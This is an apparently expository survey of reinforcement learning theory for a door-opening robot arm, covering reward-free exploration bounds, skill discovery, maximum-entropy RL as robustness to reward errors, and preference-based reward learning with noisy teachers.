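Jin and colleagues' method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.2, which is 2 per cent of the maximum return, the first term is one billion and the second is two trillion. Comparisons usually drop the second term because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. In this example, though, the second term is larger until ε falls below 1/(S²H²), or 0.0001.

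Kaufmann and colleagues reduced H⁵ to H⁴ by no longer targeting states one by one. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues reached H³ with an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n after n visits, faster than the usual 1/√n. Their result still seemed a factor of H above Jin and colleagues' lower bound of H²S²A/ε². But Ménard and colleagues pointed out that this bound was proved for dynamics that are the same at every step, while their method also handles dynamics that change between steps. Ridel and Cohen closed the gap in 2026 by proving a lower bound of H³S²A/ε² for changing dynamics.

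Differences in reward scale can also make bounds misleading. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives a bound of S²A/ε², in which H appears only inside logarithms. It assumes that the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1, so an error of 0.2 out of 10 becomes 0.02 out of 1. Using 0.2 in the bound would give 10,000 episodes, a hundred times too few. On the scale used for every result in the table, the bound is H²S²A/ε².

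| Result | Dynamics | Order of episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, sufficient | may change by step | H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 2 trillion |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, sufficient | may change by step | H⁴S²A/ε² | 100 million |
| Ménard and colleagues, sufficient | may change by step | H³S²A/ε² | 10 million |
| Ridel and Cohen, necessary | may change by step | H³S²A/ε² | 10 million |
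| Zhang and colleagues, sufficient | same at every step | H²S²A/ε² | 1 million |
| Jin and colleagues, necessary | same at every step | H²S²A/ε² | 1 million |

The factor S² arises because the agent doesn't know which differences between outcomes will affect the reward. In Jin and colleagues' construction, an action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. If the reward were known, the agent would need to learn only one number per action, its average reward. When the reward may later single out any group of end states, the agent has to learn the whole distribution, which takes about S numbers, and it has to do this at about S states. If the dynamics can change from step to step, the agent has to learn these distributions separately for each step, which adds the extra factor of H.

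For a single known reward and changing dynamics, the best possible number of episodes is of order H³SA/ε², or one million in the example. Not knowing the reward at all therefore multiplies the number of episodes by S, here ten. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this extra factor when only a limited list of rewards matters, even though the agent sees none of them while exploring. Their proof requires that the rewards on the list do not depend on the collected data. Engineers who rewrite the arm's reward after watching it break that condition, so they need the stronger guarantee that covers every reward.

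The saving also appears only when the required accuracy is high. Li and colleagues' bound has a second term, which is about 13 trillion episodes in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduce this term to 20 million, still more than the 10 million episodes that suffice for all rewards. Their bound for a list is smaller than the bound for all rewards only when ε is below about 0.09.

None of these figures can be used to plan a real training run, because they leave out large constants. Kaufmann and colleagues state their constants in full. For the example, with a 10 per cent chance of failure allowed, their guarantee requires about four trillion episodes, compared with the 100 million estimated from the order of magnitude alone.

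Their stopping rule is more useful in practice, because it depends on the data the agent has actually seen. After n visits to a state and action at step h, the agent calculates a limit on its error,

E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) }

The square root term accounts for possible error in the agent's prediction of the next step, where β grows slowly and sets the confidence level. The sum adds the possible errors from later steps. The agent always takes the action with the largest E, which leads it toward what it knows least about, and it stops when E at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. This limit on the error holds for every policy and every reward at once.

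### When the states cannot be counted

Dividing each of the 39 numbers in the Meta-World arm's state into ten levels would give 10³⁹ states, so a bound that grows with S², the square of the number of states, is useless. Any useful guarantee for a state space this large has to assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to others.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the agent is given d features of each state and action, and that the transition probabilities and the later reward are both linear in them. About d³H⁶/ε² episodes are then enough, however many states there are. If only the value of the best policy is linear in the features, the agent may need exponentially many episodes, even when transitions are deterministic. Knowing the reward would make that deterministic problem tractable.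 So would a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which gives simulated robots an advantage in reward-free practice besides speed.

*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) allows any reward. It assumes instead that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions, with the same weights at every step, and its algorithm needs about H⁴d(H + d)/ε² episodes. Both results require the designer to supply features that describe how the world moves, which is the hardest part. Nobody has such features for a door seen through a camera, and the networks that learn features from images do not have these guarantees.

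### Skills as corners

An agent that keeps only its skills has no record to plan with. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards such an agent is ready for. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s)

With three states, ρ is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point on a triangle. If an agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its ρ lies on the line between theirs. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For a reward that depends only on the state, the expected return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s), so the reward defines a direction, and the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction. At least one corner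 is always among the best points, and every corner is best for some reward.

Suppose the gripper can spend all its time to the left of the handle, at the handle, or to the right. The polytope is then the whole triangle, with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's distribution and the average over all skills:

I(S; Z) = E_z[KL(ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ)]

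The information is largest when there is one skill at each corner and the three are used equally often. The average is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and each skill diverges from it by log 3, so the information is log 3, about 1.10. For any reward given later, one of the three skills is optimal.

This does not hold in every environment. Suppose the arm has three actions whose effects don't depend on its position. The first puts the gripper on the left 80 per cent of the time and at the handle or on the right 10 per cent each, and the second is its mirror image. The third gives 40 per cent left, 40 per cent right and 20 per cent at the handle. Repeating each action gives one corner. Mutual information is highest, at 0.31, when practice is split equally between the first two corners. The third diverges from their average by only 0.04, and giving it an equal share would reduce the information to 0.22.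 Even if a hundred skills were allowed, they would all be copies of the first two. But if the later reward is for time at the handle, the third action is the best policy and earns twice as much as either skill.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this is typical. Every skill in use must have the same divergence from the average, which gives one equation per skill. The unknowns are the average's S − 1 free coordinates and the common divergence, so at most S distinct skills can satisfy the equations, barring coincidences in the positions of the corners. There can be as many as A^S corners. With 10 states and four actions, there are at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Including actions in the mutual information does not fix this, and in one worked example the skills still covered only three of six corners.

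### The average as a starting point

In the same paper, Eysenbach and colleagues prove a more favourable result about the skills taken together. Suppose the agent starts from a distribution ρ, an adversary picks the reward, and the agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*. The agent's total loss is its remaining regret plus a penalty for moving, KL(ρ* ‖ ρ). The starting distribution with the smallest worst-case loss is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information, and this loss equals the mutual information.

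The agent can always move to the optimal distribution ρ⁺, where its regret is zero and its total loss is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). Its loss therefore never has to exceed the divergence from ρ to the furthest achievable distribution. The adversary can force a loss this large by choosing the reward r(s) = log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), because stopping before ρ⁺ then doesn't reduce the total. The best starting distribution is thus the one that minimizes the divergence to the furthest achievable distribution. A classical theorem of information theory shows that this is the average of the most informative skills.

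In the three-corner world, the penalty for starting from the uniform average is at most log 3, or 1.10, while the penalty for starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) could be log 4, or 1.39. In the less convenient world, the skill the agent failed to learn is only 0.04 away from the average, so the agent can miss the best policy for a reward and still start close to it.

The theorem's weak point is how it measures the difficulty of adaptation. It assumes that the agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another, which would require knowing how each change to the policy alters the states it visits. A real agent adjusts network weights using data it still has to collect, and two distributions that are close in KL divergence may need very different weights. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call their model of adaptation idealised. The theorem also covers only mutual information,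 with the share of practice given to each skill chosen freely, whereas DIAYN gives every skill an equal share and adds a reward for random actions. The theorem is therefore consistent with the URLB results, in which practice with DIAYN hurt performance on the Jaco arm, and it does not guarantee that ordinary fine-tuning will benefit from skills.

### One policy for a family of rewards

If the reward is an input to the policy, the agent can respond to a new reward without further training. Forward-backward representations use the fact that return is a sum of state visits multiplied by rewards. One network, B, summarises the states an agent might visit, and another, F, summarises where an action leads under each of many policies. Given a reward, the program averages r(s)B(s) over recorded states to get a vector z, and the agent takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. The functional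 reward encoding method instead trains a network to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a short code, then trains a policy on many artificial rewards with that code as an input. In both methods, the accuracy of the networks and the coverage of their training data limit how well the agent can respond to a new reward.

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) starts from a reward that engineers already have but may want to adjust. The reward must be made of known components, such as progress and effort. The agent acts to maximize the original, or nominal, reward and stores the components of every step. Training then recalculates the reward with other weights. For example, suppose a step opens the door by 0.3 units and uses 2 units of force. If force has a weight of −0.1, the step earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the weight is −0.4, it earns 0.3 −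 0.8 = −0.5. The policy receives the weights as an input, so it can learn from both versions. By default, half of the training uses the nominal weights and half uses alternatives, typically between a quarter and four times the nominal values.

The alternative rewards improved performance even on the nominal reward, by about 10 per cent across 23 control tasks, but gave no benefit when the network that estimates returns was small. Nauman and colleagues also changed the requested behaviour after training on three tasks, asking for a different running speed, standing height or penalty on effort. The average score on these new objectives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on the nominal reward alone. Scores fell as the request moved further from the nominal reward, because the agent had collected little experience of the requested behaviour. Letting it explore under the alternative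 rewards as well widened its range but reduced its performance on the nominal reward.

In a further comparison on ten tasks, forward-backward representations did much worse than reward conditioning. But each method had only 500,000 steps of interaction, and forward-backward methods usually learn from far more reward-free data. The result favours reward conditioning when experience is scarce and a nominal reward exists, but gives little evidence about which method would do better after long practice without a reward.

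### Which to choose

If the later reward could be anything and the world has few enough states to count, engineers should have the agent collect a record that covers the world well, then plan from it. Of the three approaches, only this one has a guarantee for every reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues give a rule for when to stop collecting.

If the engineers know the components of the reward but not their weights, a reward-conditioned policy is the better choice. They should test it at the weights furthest from the nominal ones before relying on it. No setting of the weights will account for a component that nobody recorded, such as the noise of a slamming door.

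Skills suit the remaining case, in which the world is too large to explore fully, the components are unknown, and the agent can keep training once it is given a reward. The theory does not cover that later training, so engineers should also train a policy from scratch for comparison and keep the skills only if they give a better start.

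## Acting while the reward is still unknown

A robot arm may have to act before anyone has decided what to reward. Suppose the engineers can list the tasks a person might want done at the door and give each a probability, but the arm learns which one the person wanted only by doing it. If it always picks the most likely task, it may never succeed. Eysenbach and Levine worked out when it is better to choose at random. Their answer leads to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which DIAYN uses to spread out its skills.

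### A cookie in one of two jars

An agent is looking for a cookie hidden in one of two jars. It believes the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. It opens one jar per try until it finds the cookie, which stays in the same jar throughout. Eysenbach and Levine assume that the agent has no memory, so it follows the same policy π on every try.

If the cookie is in jar i, each try succeeds with probability π_i, and the average number of tries is 1/π_i. Averaging over the agent's belief p gives

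expected tries = Σ p_i / π_i

With a regret of 1 for each failed try, the expected regret is this number minus one, so the same policy minimises both.

To find that policy, consider a small increase δ in π_i. It reduces the expected number of tries by about δ p_i/π_i². At the minimum, this saving must be the same for every jar, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability from one jar to another. So p_i/π_i² is a constant, which means that π_i is proportional to the square root of p_i:

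π_i = √p_i / Σ √p_j

The expected number of tries is then (Σ √p_j)².

| Policy | Opens left | Opens right | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier jar | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Uniform choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Probability matching | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.8 |

An agent that always opens the left jar finds the cookie on the first try four times in five and otherwise never finds it, so the average number of tries is infinite. Probability matching, which means choosing each jar with the probability that it holds the cookie, averages 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2 tries. With N jars it always averages N tries, the same as uniform choice, so the agent gains nothing from its belief. The square-root rule does better because it opens the unlikely jar more often than matching does, which shortens the longest searches.

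Eysenbach and Levine were partly trying to explain why ants, pigeons and people often match probabilities. In one comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the better option. If someone hides a new cookie at random before every try, the rats' strategy works better. Always opening the left jar takes 1.25 tries on average, compared with 1.67 for the square-root rule. Random choice helps only if the target stays the same from one try to the next.

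### What memory changes

An agent that remembers its failures opens the left jar first and, if that one is empty, opens the right one. This takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 tries on average, a third fewer than the square-root rule needs, and involves no randomness. With ten equally likely jars, a systematic search averages 5.5 tries, compared with 10 for the best policy without memory.

Eysenbach and Levine call the assumption of no memory "admittedly strong", but defend it for settings in which failing at one task reveals nothing about the true task. Memory becomes less useful when failures carry less information. If the agent overlooks the cookie half the time, even when it looks in the right jar, the square-root rule needs 3.6 tries and the best search with memory needs 3.0. The reduction in tries from using memory therefore falls from a third to a sixth. It falls to about 7 per cent as the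 chance of noticing the cookie approaches zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a physician who doesn't know a patient's illness prescribes one treatment after another until the patient recovers. This example fits the assumption poorly, because physicians keep records and don't normally repeat a treatment at random after it has failed. The square-root rule better describes a robot whose policy depends only on what it currently sees and whose surroundings look the same after each failure. If engineers can give that robot a record of what it has tried, they should do so before adding randomness.

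### From jars to maximum-entropy learning

For a single choice, maximum-entropy learning maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. This objective can be rewritten as

Σ π_i r_i + H[π] = log Σ exp(r_i) − KL(π ‖ π*), where π*_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. The best policy therefore chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r_i). If the reward for opening jar i is ½ log p_i, this policy follows the square-root rule. In the example, the rewards are −0.11 for the left jar and −0.80 for the right. If the reward were log p_i, the agent would match probabilities instead.

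Eysenbach and Levine extend the argument to tasks with many steps, where the hidden target is a whole sequence of states and actions. The agent should produce each sequence with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being the target. They prove that if some policy can do this, a reward function exists for which maximum-entropy learning finds that policy. They acknowledge that the proof is not constructive. Its reward is the logarithm of the best policy's action probabilities, plus a constant, so writing it down requires already knowing the policy.

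When the target depends only on the final state and action, the agent can be given a reward of half the logarithm of the target's probability at the last step and nothing before. This calculation assumes that the agent must reproduce one exact path. If any path to the right place counts, the agent will go too often to places that many paths lead to. Suppose a cookie is equally likely to be in either of two places, one reached by a single path and the other by nine. With equal final rewards, a maximum-entropy agent chooses evenly among the ten paths. It therefore goes to the second place nine times in ten and needs 5.6 tries on average to find the cookie, compared with 2 if it split its tries evenly between the places.

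In their experiment, the agent chose among five options and received noisy rewards based on ½ log p. Over ten random problems, it converged to the policy with the least regret. This confirms the algebra for a single choice, but the experimenters had built the belief into the reward, and in practice someone would have to supply that belief.

### A game against an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine also consider a reward that an adversary can change. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then picks the reward function from a permitted set that gives that policy the lowest return. The agent tries to maximize this lowest return. If it always takes the same action, the adversary can lower the reward for that action.

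The link to entropy comes from a standard identity. For any second distribution q over the actions,

H[π] = min_q E_π[−log q(a)]

and the minimum is at q = π. Adding the expected reward to both sides turns the maximum-entropy objective into

min_q E_π[r(a) − log q(a)]

Expected reward plus entropy is the return that the agent can guarantee when an adversary may replace the reward r with r − log q for any distribution q. The same holds in tasks with many steps, where the adversary chooses a distribution q(a | s) for each state. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the return guaranteed against this adversary.

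Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0. The maximum-entropy policy chooses them in the ratio e to 1, so its probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary's best reply is to set q to the same probabilities. The first action then gives 1 − log 0.73 = 1.31 and the second gives 0 − log 0.27 = 1.31. Because these rewards are equal, the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. Always taking the first action would guarantee only 1, and choosing evenly would guarantee 1.19.

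The adversary in this game raised both rewards. A probability is never greater than 1, so −log q is never negative and no altered reward can be lower than the original. Eysenbach and Levine point out that every reward in the set is "easier" than the one the agent trained on. This makes the guarantee hard to use, because engineers usually worry that an action is worth less than they thought.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, obtain a more useful guarantee by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies. If π₀ chooses uniformly between two actions, the penalty equals log 2 minus the entropy, so the objective changes only by a constant and the best policy stays the same. But the adversary may now reduce the reward of action a by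 an amount Δ(a), provided that

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

where α is the weight on the penalty. A negative Δ is an increase. In the example with α = 1, the adversary cuts the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both pay 0.62. The original reward is also in the set, since Δ = 0 satisfies the condition.

Eysenbach and Levine had already shown that adding the same constant to every reward in the set does not change the best policy. The two analyses therefore describe the same behaviour, but differ in which rewards the guarantee covers and in how much return is guaranteed.

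### Which errors the guarantee covers

The condition on Δ forces the adversary to offset every cut with an increase elsewhere, but it can still change which action is best. With α = 1, it may change the rewards from (1, 0) to (0.51, 1), because the increase of 1 for the second action offsets the cut of 0.49 to the first. The agent still earns 0.64 on average, while an agent that always took the first action would earn 0.51.

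But the set does not include the reversed reward, (0, 1). That would require Δ = (1, −1), for which the sum is ½(e + 1/e) = 1.54, above the limit of 1. Increasing α does not bring the reversed reward into the set, because ½(exp(1/α) + exp(−1/α)) is greater than 1 for every α. If the reversed reward is the true one, as it would be if someone confused "open" with "close" when writing the reward, the agent earns 0.27, less than half the guaranteed 0.62.

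A larger α does cover bigger cuts, at a cost in guaranteed return:

| Weight α | Chance of the first action | Guaranteed return | Upper limit on a cut to one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 3.47 |

In Eysenbach and Levine's version, a larger α appears to shrink the protected set, which they found surprising. Their version has no reference policy, so a larger α requires the adversary to raise the rewards further, which moves the set away from the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues show that when the reference policy is included, more randomness protects against larger changes to the reward, as expected.

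Engineers who can list the rewards they are worried about could look for a training reward whose protected set includes them all. Eysenbach and Levine prove that some training reward always produces the best worst-case policy for a given list, but finding that reward exactly again requires already knowing the policy. Their approximate method alternates between improving the training reward, while keeping the listed rewards inside its protected set, and computing the maximum-entropy policy for that reward. On ten problems with five actions and five possible rewards, the method reached 0.91 of the best worst-case return, compared with 0.60 for choosing at random and 0.56 for training on the lowest reward listed for each action. These problems had only one step, and the method needs the full list of rewards in advance.

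### A budget for the whole episode

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider a stronger adversary, which has one budget ε for the whole episode instead of a limit in each state. It may replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp(r(s_t, a) − r̃(s_t, a)) ] ≤ ε

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The expectation is over the states that the policy visits, so the set of altered rewards depends on the policy, and the guarantees for two policies don't necessarily cover the same errors. The adversary can base its changes on where the agent tends to go, and can make large changes in a few of those states as long as it makes up for them in others.

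Their theorem equates the worst return over this set with the maximum-entropy objective for some positive ε, but it omits a term. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the guaranteed return is the maximum-entropy objective minus ε. In the two-action example, a budget ε of zero gives 1.31, and a budget of log 2 gives 0.62, as in the analysis by Brekelmans and colleagues. Since ε is a constant, the best policy is the same for every budget.

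To test the theorem, Eysenbach and Levine trained standard and maximum-entropy agents on four simulated control tasks. Both did well on the original reward, r, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well on the worst-case reward, r − log π. This is weak evidence that maximum-entropy training protects against realistic mistakes in the reward. The average of r − log π under a policy is the policy's return plus its entropy, which is almost exactly what the maximum-entropy agents were trained to maximise.

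An experiment with a robot inserting a peg into a hole is more informative. After training, the researchers searched for the worst direction in which to move the hole. With small shifts, both the standard and the maximum-entropy agent succeeded nearly every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts both failed. The standard agent always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many, some of which still worked. Moving the hole also moves the place where the agent earns its reward, so the test resembles a small error about the goal.

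### Rewards that differ only on paper

Many rewards in a protected set differ from the original but leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Potential-based reward shaping produces such rewards by assigning a number Φ(s) to each state s and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that both lead from one state to the same next state. If each action's reward can be anything between 0 and 1, the possible rewards fill a square, but only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice of action.

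An adversary that searches the whole square can spend updates on reward changes that don't affect the agent's choices. With exact calculations, nothing would push it in those directions, but noisy estimates make it drift along them. In a small grid world, Liu and colleagues found that a persistent share of the adversary's updates went to such changes. Their method learns a function Φ and subtracts its shaping term from the reward, which leaves one representative for each group of equivalent rewards.

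They prove that this does not change the guaranteed return, so any benefit must come from easier training. On eight tasks, including simulated walking, Atari games and a robot hand turning a pen, the average return, measured with the original reward, rose by 17.6 per cent with an entropy bonus and by 39.0 per cent with a KL penalty.

The results were much worse when the training reward was seriously wrong. Liu and colleagues added random shifts to the reward during training, so that moving backwards could also be rewarded, then scored the agents on the original reward. Without shifts, the two-legged walker scored 2,862 with the ordinary entropy bonus and 3,386 with their method. With large shifts, the scores fell to −260 and −188, and neither agent had learned to walk forwards usefully. As in the two-action example, a modest preference for randomness gives little protection when the reward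 favours the wrong behaviour.

### Trying actions that do harm

A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some chance, including harmful ones. Suppose a safe action has reward 0, a harmful one has reward −5, and α is 1. The agent takes the harmful action with probability 0.0067, or about seven times in 1,000 steps. To keep the chance of taking it at all in 1,000 steps below 1 per cent, the reward gap would have to be about 11.5. Setting a penalty that large requires knowing in advance that the action is harmful, which the engineers may not know when the reward is unknown.

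The square-root rule has the same weakness because it counts every failed try equally. If mistakenly opening the right jar does ten times as much harm as mistakenly opening the left one, the policy with the least expected harm opens the right jar 14 per cent of the time instead of 33. Minimising the average number of tries is the wrong aim if a single mistake can break the door or injure someone.

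Rewarding entropy can make an agent safer when the harm is already known. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines an entropy bonus with penalties for failure. An agent walking near a cliff keeps away from places where few safe actions remain, because fewer options mean lower future entropy. The resulting policies still worked when random disturbances to their actions were stronger than in training. This protection depends on the designer identifying the failures and setting large enough penalties for them.

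Too much entropy can also prevent an agent from learning a task that allows little variation. In a state where four actions are equally good, the entropy bonus with α = 1 is log 4, or 1.39 per step. A narrow sequence of exact movements earns almost no bonus, so it needs about 1.39 more reward per step to make up the difference. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) reports that maximum-entropy methods can fail for this reason on control tasks that need precise actions, even where ordinary methods succeed. A robot arm that has to turn a stiff handle in one particular way may therefore need less randomness once it reaches the handle, even if its engineers are still unsure what the person wants done with the door.

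## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and measuring its uncertainty

An agent that spreads its attempts over several possible rewards still needs someone to tell it which reward is right. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher does this by choosing between pairs of segments, or short clips of behaviour, and these choices train a reward model. Christiano and colleagues worked out the procedure for large neural networks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons it needs, and several later methods, including RUNE, add to the PEBBLE system.

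### How PEBBLE works

The arm first practises for 10,000 steps without a reward. A teacher who sees two clips of an untrained arm twitching has little to choose between, so questions asked at this point would be wasted. Unlike DIAYN, PEBBLE trains only one policy during practice and rewards it for state entropy, meaning for spreading its visits widely. Calculating the entropy exactly would require the probability of every state, so the program uses distances instead:

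r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among all the states in the arm's memory. A state in a crowded region has close neighbours, so it gets a small reward. Each doubling of the distance adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward.

In the door-opening task, the program then pauses every 2,400 steps and asks the teacher to compare 64 pairs of ten-step segments from memory. The teacher picks the better segment or calls the two equal. The program updates the reward model on all the answers so far, recalculates the reward of every step in memory, and lets the arm continue. Until the next pause, SAC trains the policy on steps drawn from that memory. For this and three similar tasks, Lee and colleagues set limits of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons and had a script make them using the benchmark's own reward. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about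 11 hours.

Recalculating the stored rewards lets PEBBLE reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because the reward model keeps changing. SAC reuses stored experience and so needs far less of it, but a stored step might have a reward of 0.5 from an early model when the current model would give it −0.2. On a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons, recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably, and practice without a reward improved it further. With the same number of comparisons on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did worse than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

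The switch from practice to learned rewards is a weak point. PEBBLE keeps the practised policy but resets the network that estimates returns. If that network then learns from a poor early reward model, it can undo what the arm learned in practice. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the reward model to predict the state-entropy reward during practice and keeps all the networks afterwards. With a teacher who was wrong 10 per cent of the time, this change alone raised a two-legged walker's average return from 749 to 821, though individual runs varied by about 100.

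PEBBLE also worked with human teachers, who were the researchers themselves. They taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and the four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. A walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons, Lee and colleagues trained a walker that used both legs.

### From choices to a reward

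Let R₁ and R₀ be the sums of the model's predicted rewards over two segments, and let P be the probability that the teacher prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the sums:

log [P / (1 − P)] = R₁ − R₀

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₀))) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀))

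P is 0.5 if the sums are equal, 0.73 if they are 2 and 1, and 0.993 if the difference is 5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who will win.

Fitting the model means finding the network weights that make the teacher's actual answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum, the cross-entropy loss:

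loss = −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the teacher chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. At P = 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher chose the first segment and 1.31 if the teacher chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − y, so an unexpected answer changes the model more than an expected one, here by a factor of 0.73 to 0.27.

Each answer compares only the total rewards of two segments. Learning how much each step contributes therefore takes many comparisons, such as between segments in which the gripper reaches the handle with and without turning it. Single-step segments would avoid this problem, but on the four-legged robot the reward model learned less from them than from longer ones. Lee and colleagues believe this is because longer segments give more context.

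A single wrong answer from the teacher can badly distort the fit. If the sums differ by 10 and the teacher mistakenly picks the worse segment, the loss for that answer is 10, about the same as the total loss for 32 answers that match the model's prediction at P = 0.73.

To limit the loss from any single answer, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The probability of any answer is then at least 0.05, so the loss is at most 3. PEBBLE uses P unchanged.

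### Teachers who make mistakes

A script that always picks the segment with the higher true reward is an unrealistic teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of simulated teachers that each depart from this ideal in one way:

- The stochastic teacher chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often errs when two segments are close.
- The mistaken teacher reverses its answer 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice.
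- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither segment earns enough reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the difference is small.
- The myopic teacher gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 25-step clip counts 8 per cent as much as the last.

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well with teachers who skipped comparisons or declared ties, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' figures for PEBBLE, as average return for two walking robots and success rate for two robot-arm tasks.

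| Teacher | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100 | 48 |
| Wrong 30 per cent of the time | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

The differences among the first four hammer scores mean little, because the runs varied by 34 to 45 points. On the four-legged robot, *B-Pref* also found that allowing ties and skipped questions helped. This is probably because a teacher who must always choose gives a definite preference even when the difference is negligible, and the model then tries to reproduce that preference.

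The scores in the last row are low even though Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many comparisons at that error rate as at rates below 20 per cent. The extra comparisons may have been too few to make up for the information lost to the teacher's errors. If the teacher errs 30 per cent of the time, an answer to an evenly balanced question carries only 0.082 nats, about an eighth of the 0.693 nats that a perfect answer carries.

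*RIME* filters the answers using the current reward model. It ignores those whose probability under the model falls below a threshold that adapts during training, and reverses any whose probability is below one in a thousand. When 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, the full method raised the walker's return from 431 to 741 and the success rate at pressing a button from 22 to 80 per cent. Such a filter may also discard correct answers when a mistaken reward model assigns them a low probability.

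Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach the hopper a backflip. The students' answers differed from those of an expert-written reward nearly 40 per cent of the time, yet *RIME* learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these answers. If the errors had been random, the 100 answers would have carried only about 2 nats of information in total. The students therefore probably disagreed with the expert-written reward mainly on close pairs, or had a different idea of a good backflip. Simulated mistakes, which are equally likely on every pair, reproduce neither pattern.

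### Which pairs to show

Answers take effort to collect, so the program should ideally ask the questions whose answers would improve the agent most. Calculating that improvement would require predicting how a newly trained policy would behave after each possible answer, so in practice researchers use simpler rules.

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. Entropy sampling picks pairs whose P is closest to 0.5. Disagreement sampling uses a reward ensemble (several reward models trained on the same choices) and picks the pairs on which their values of P vary most. Coverage sampling picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, without using the predictions.

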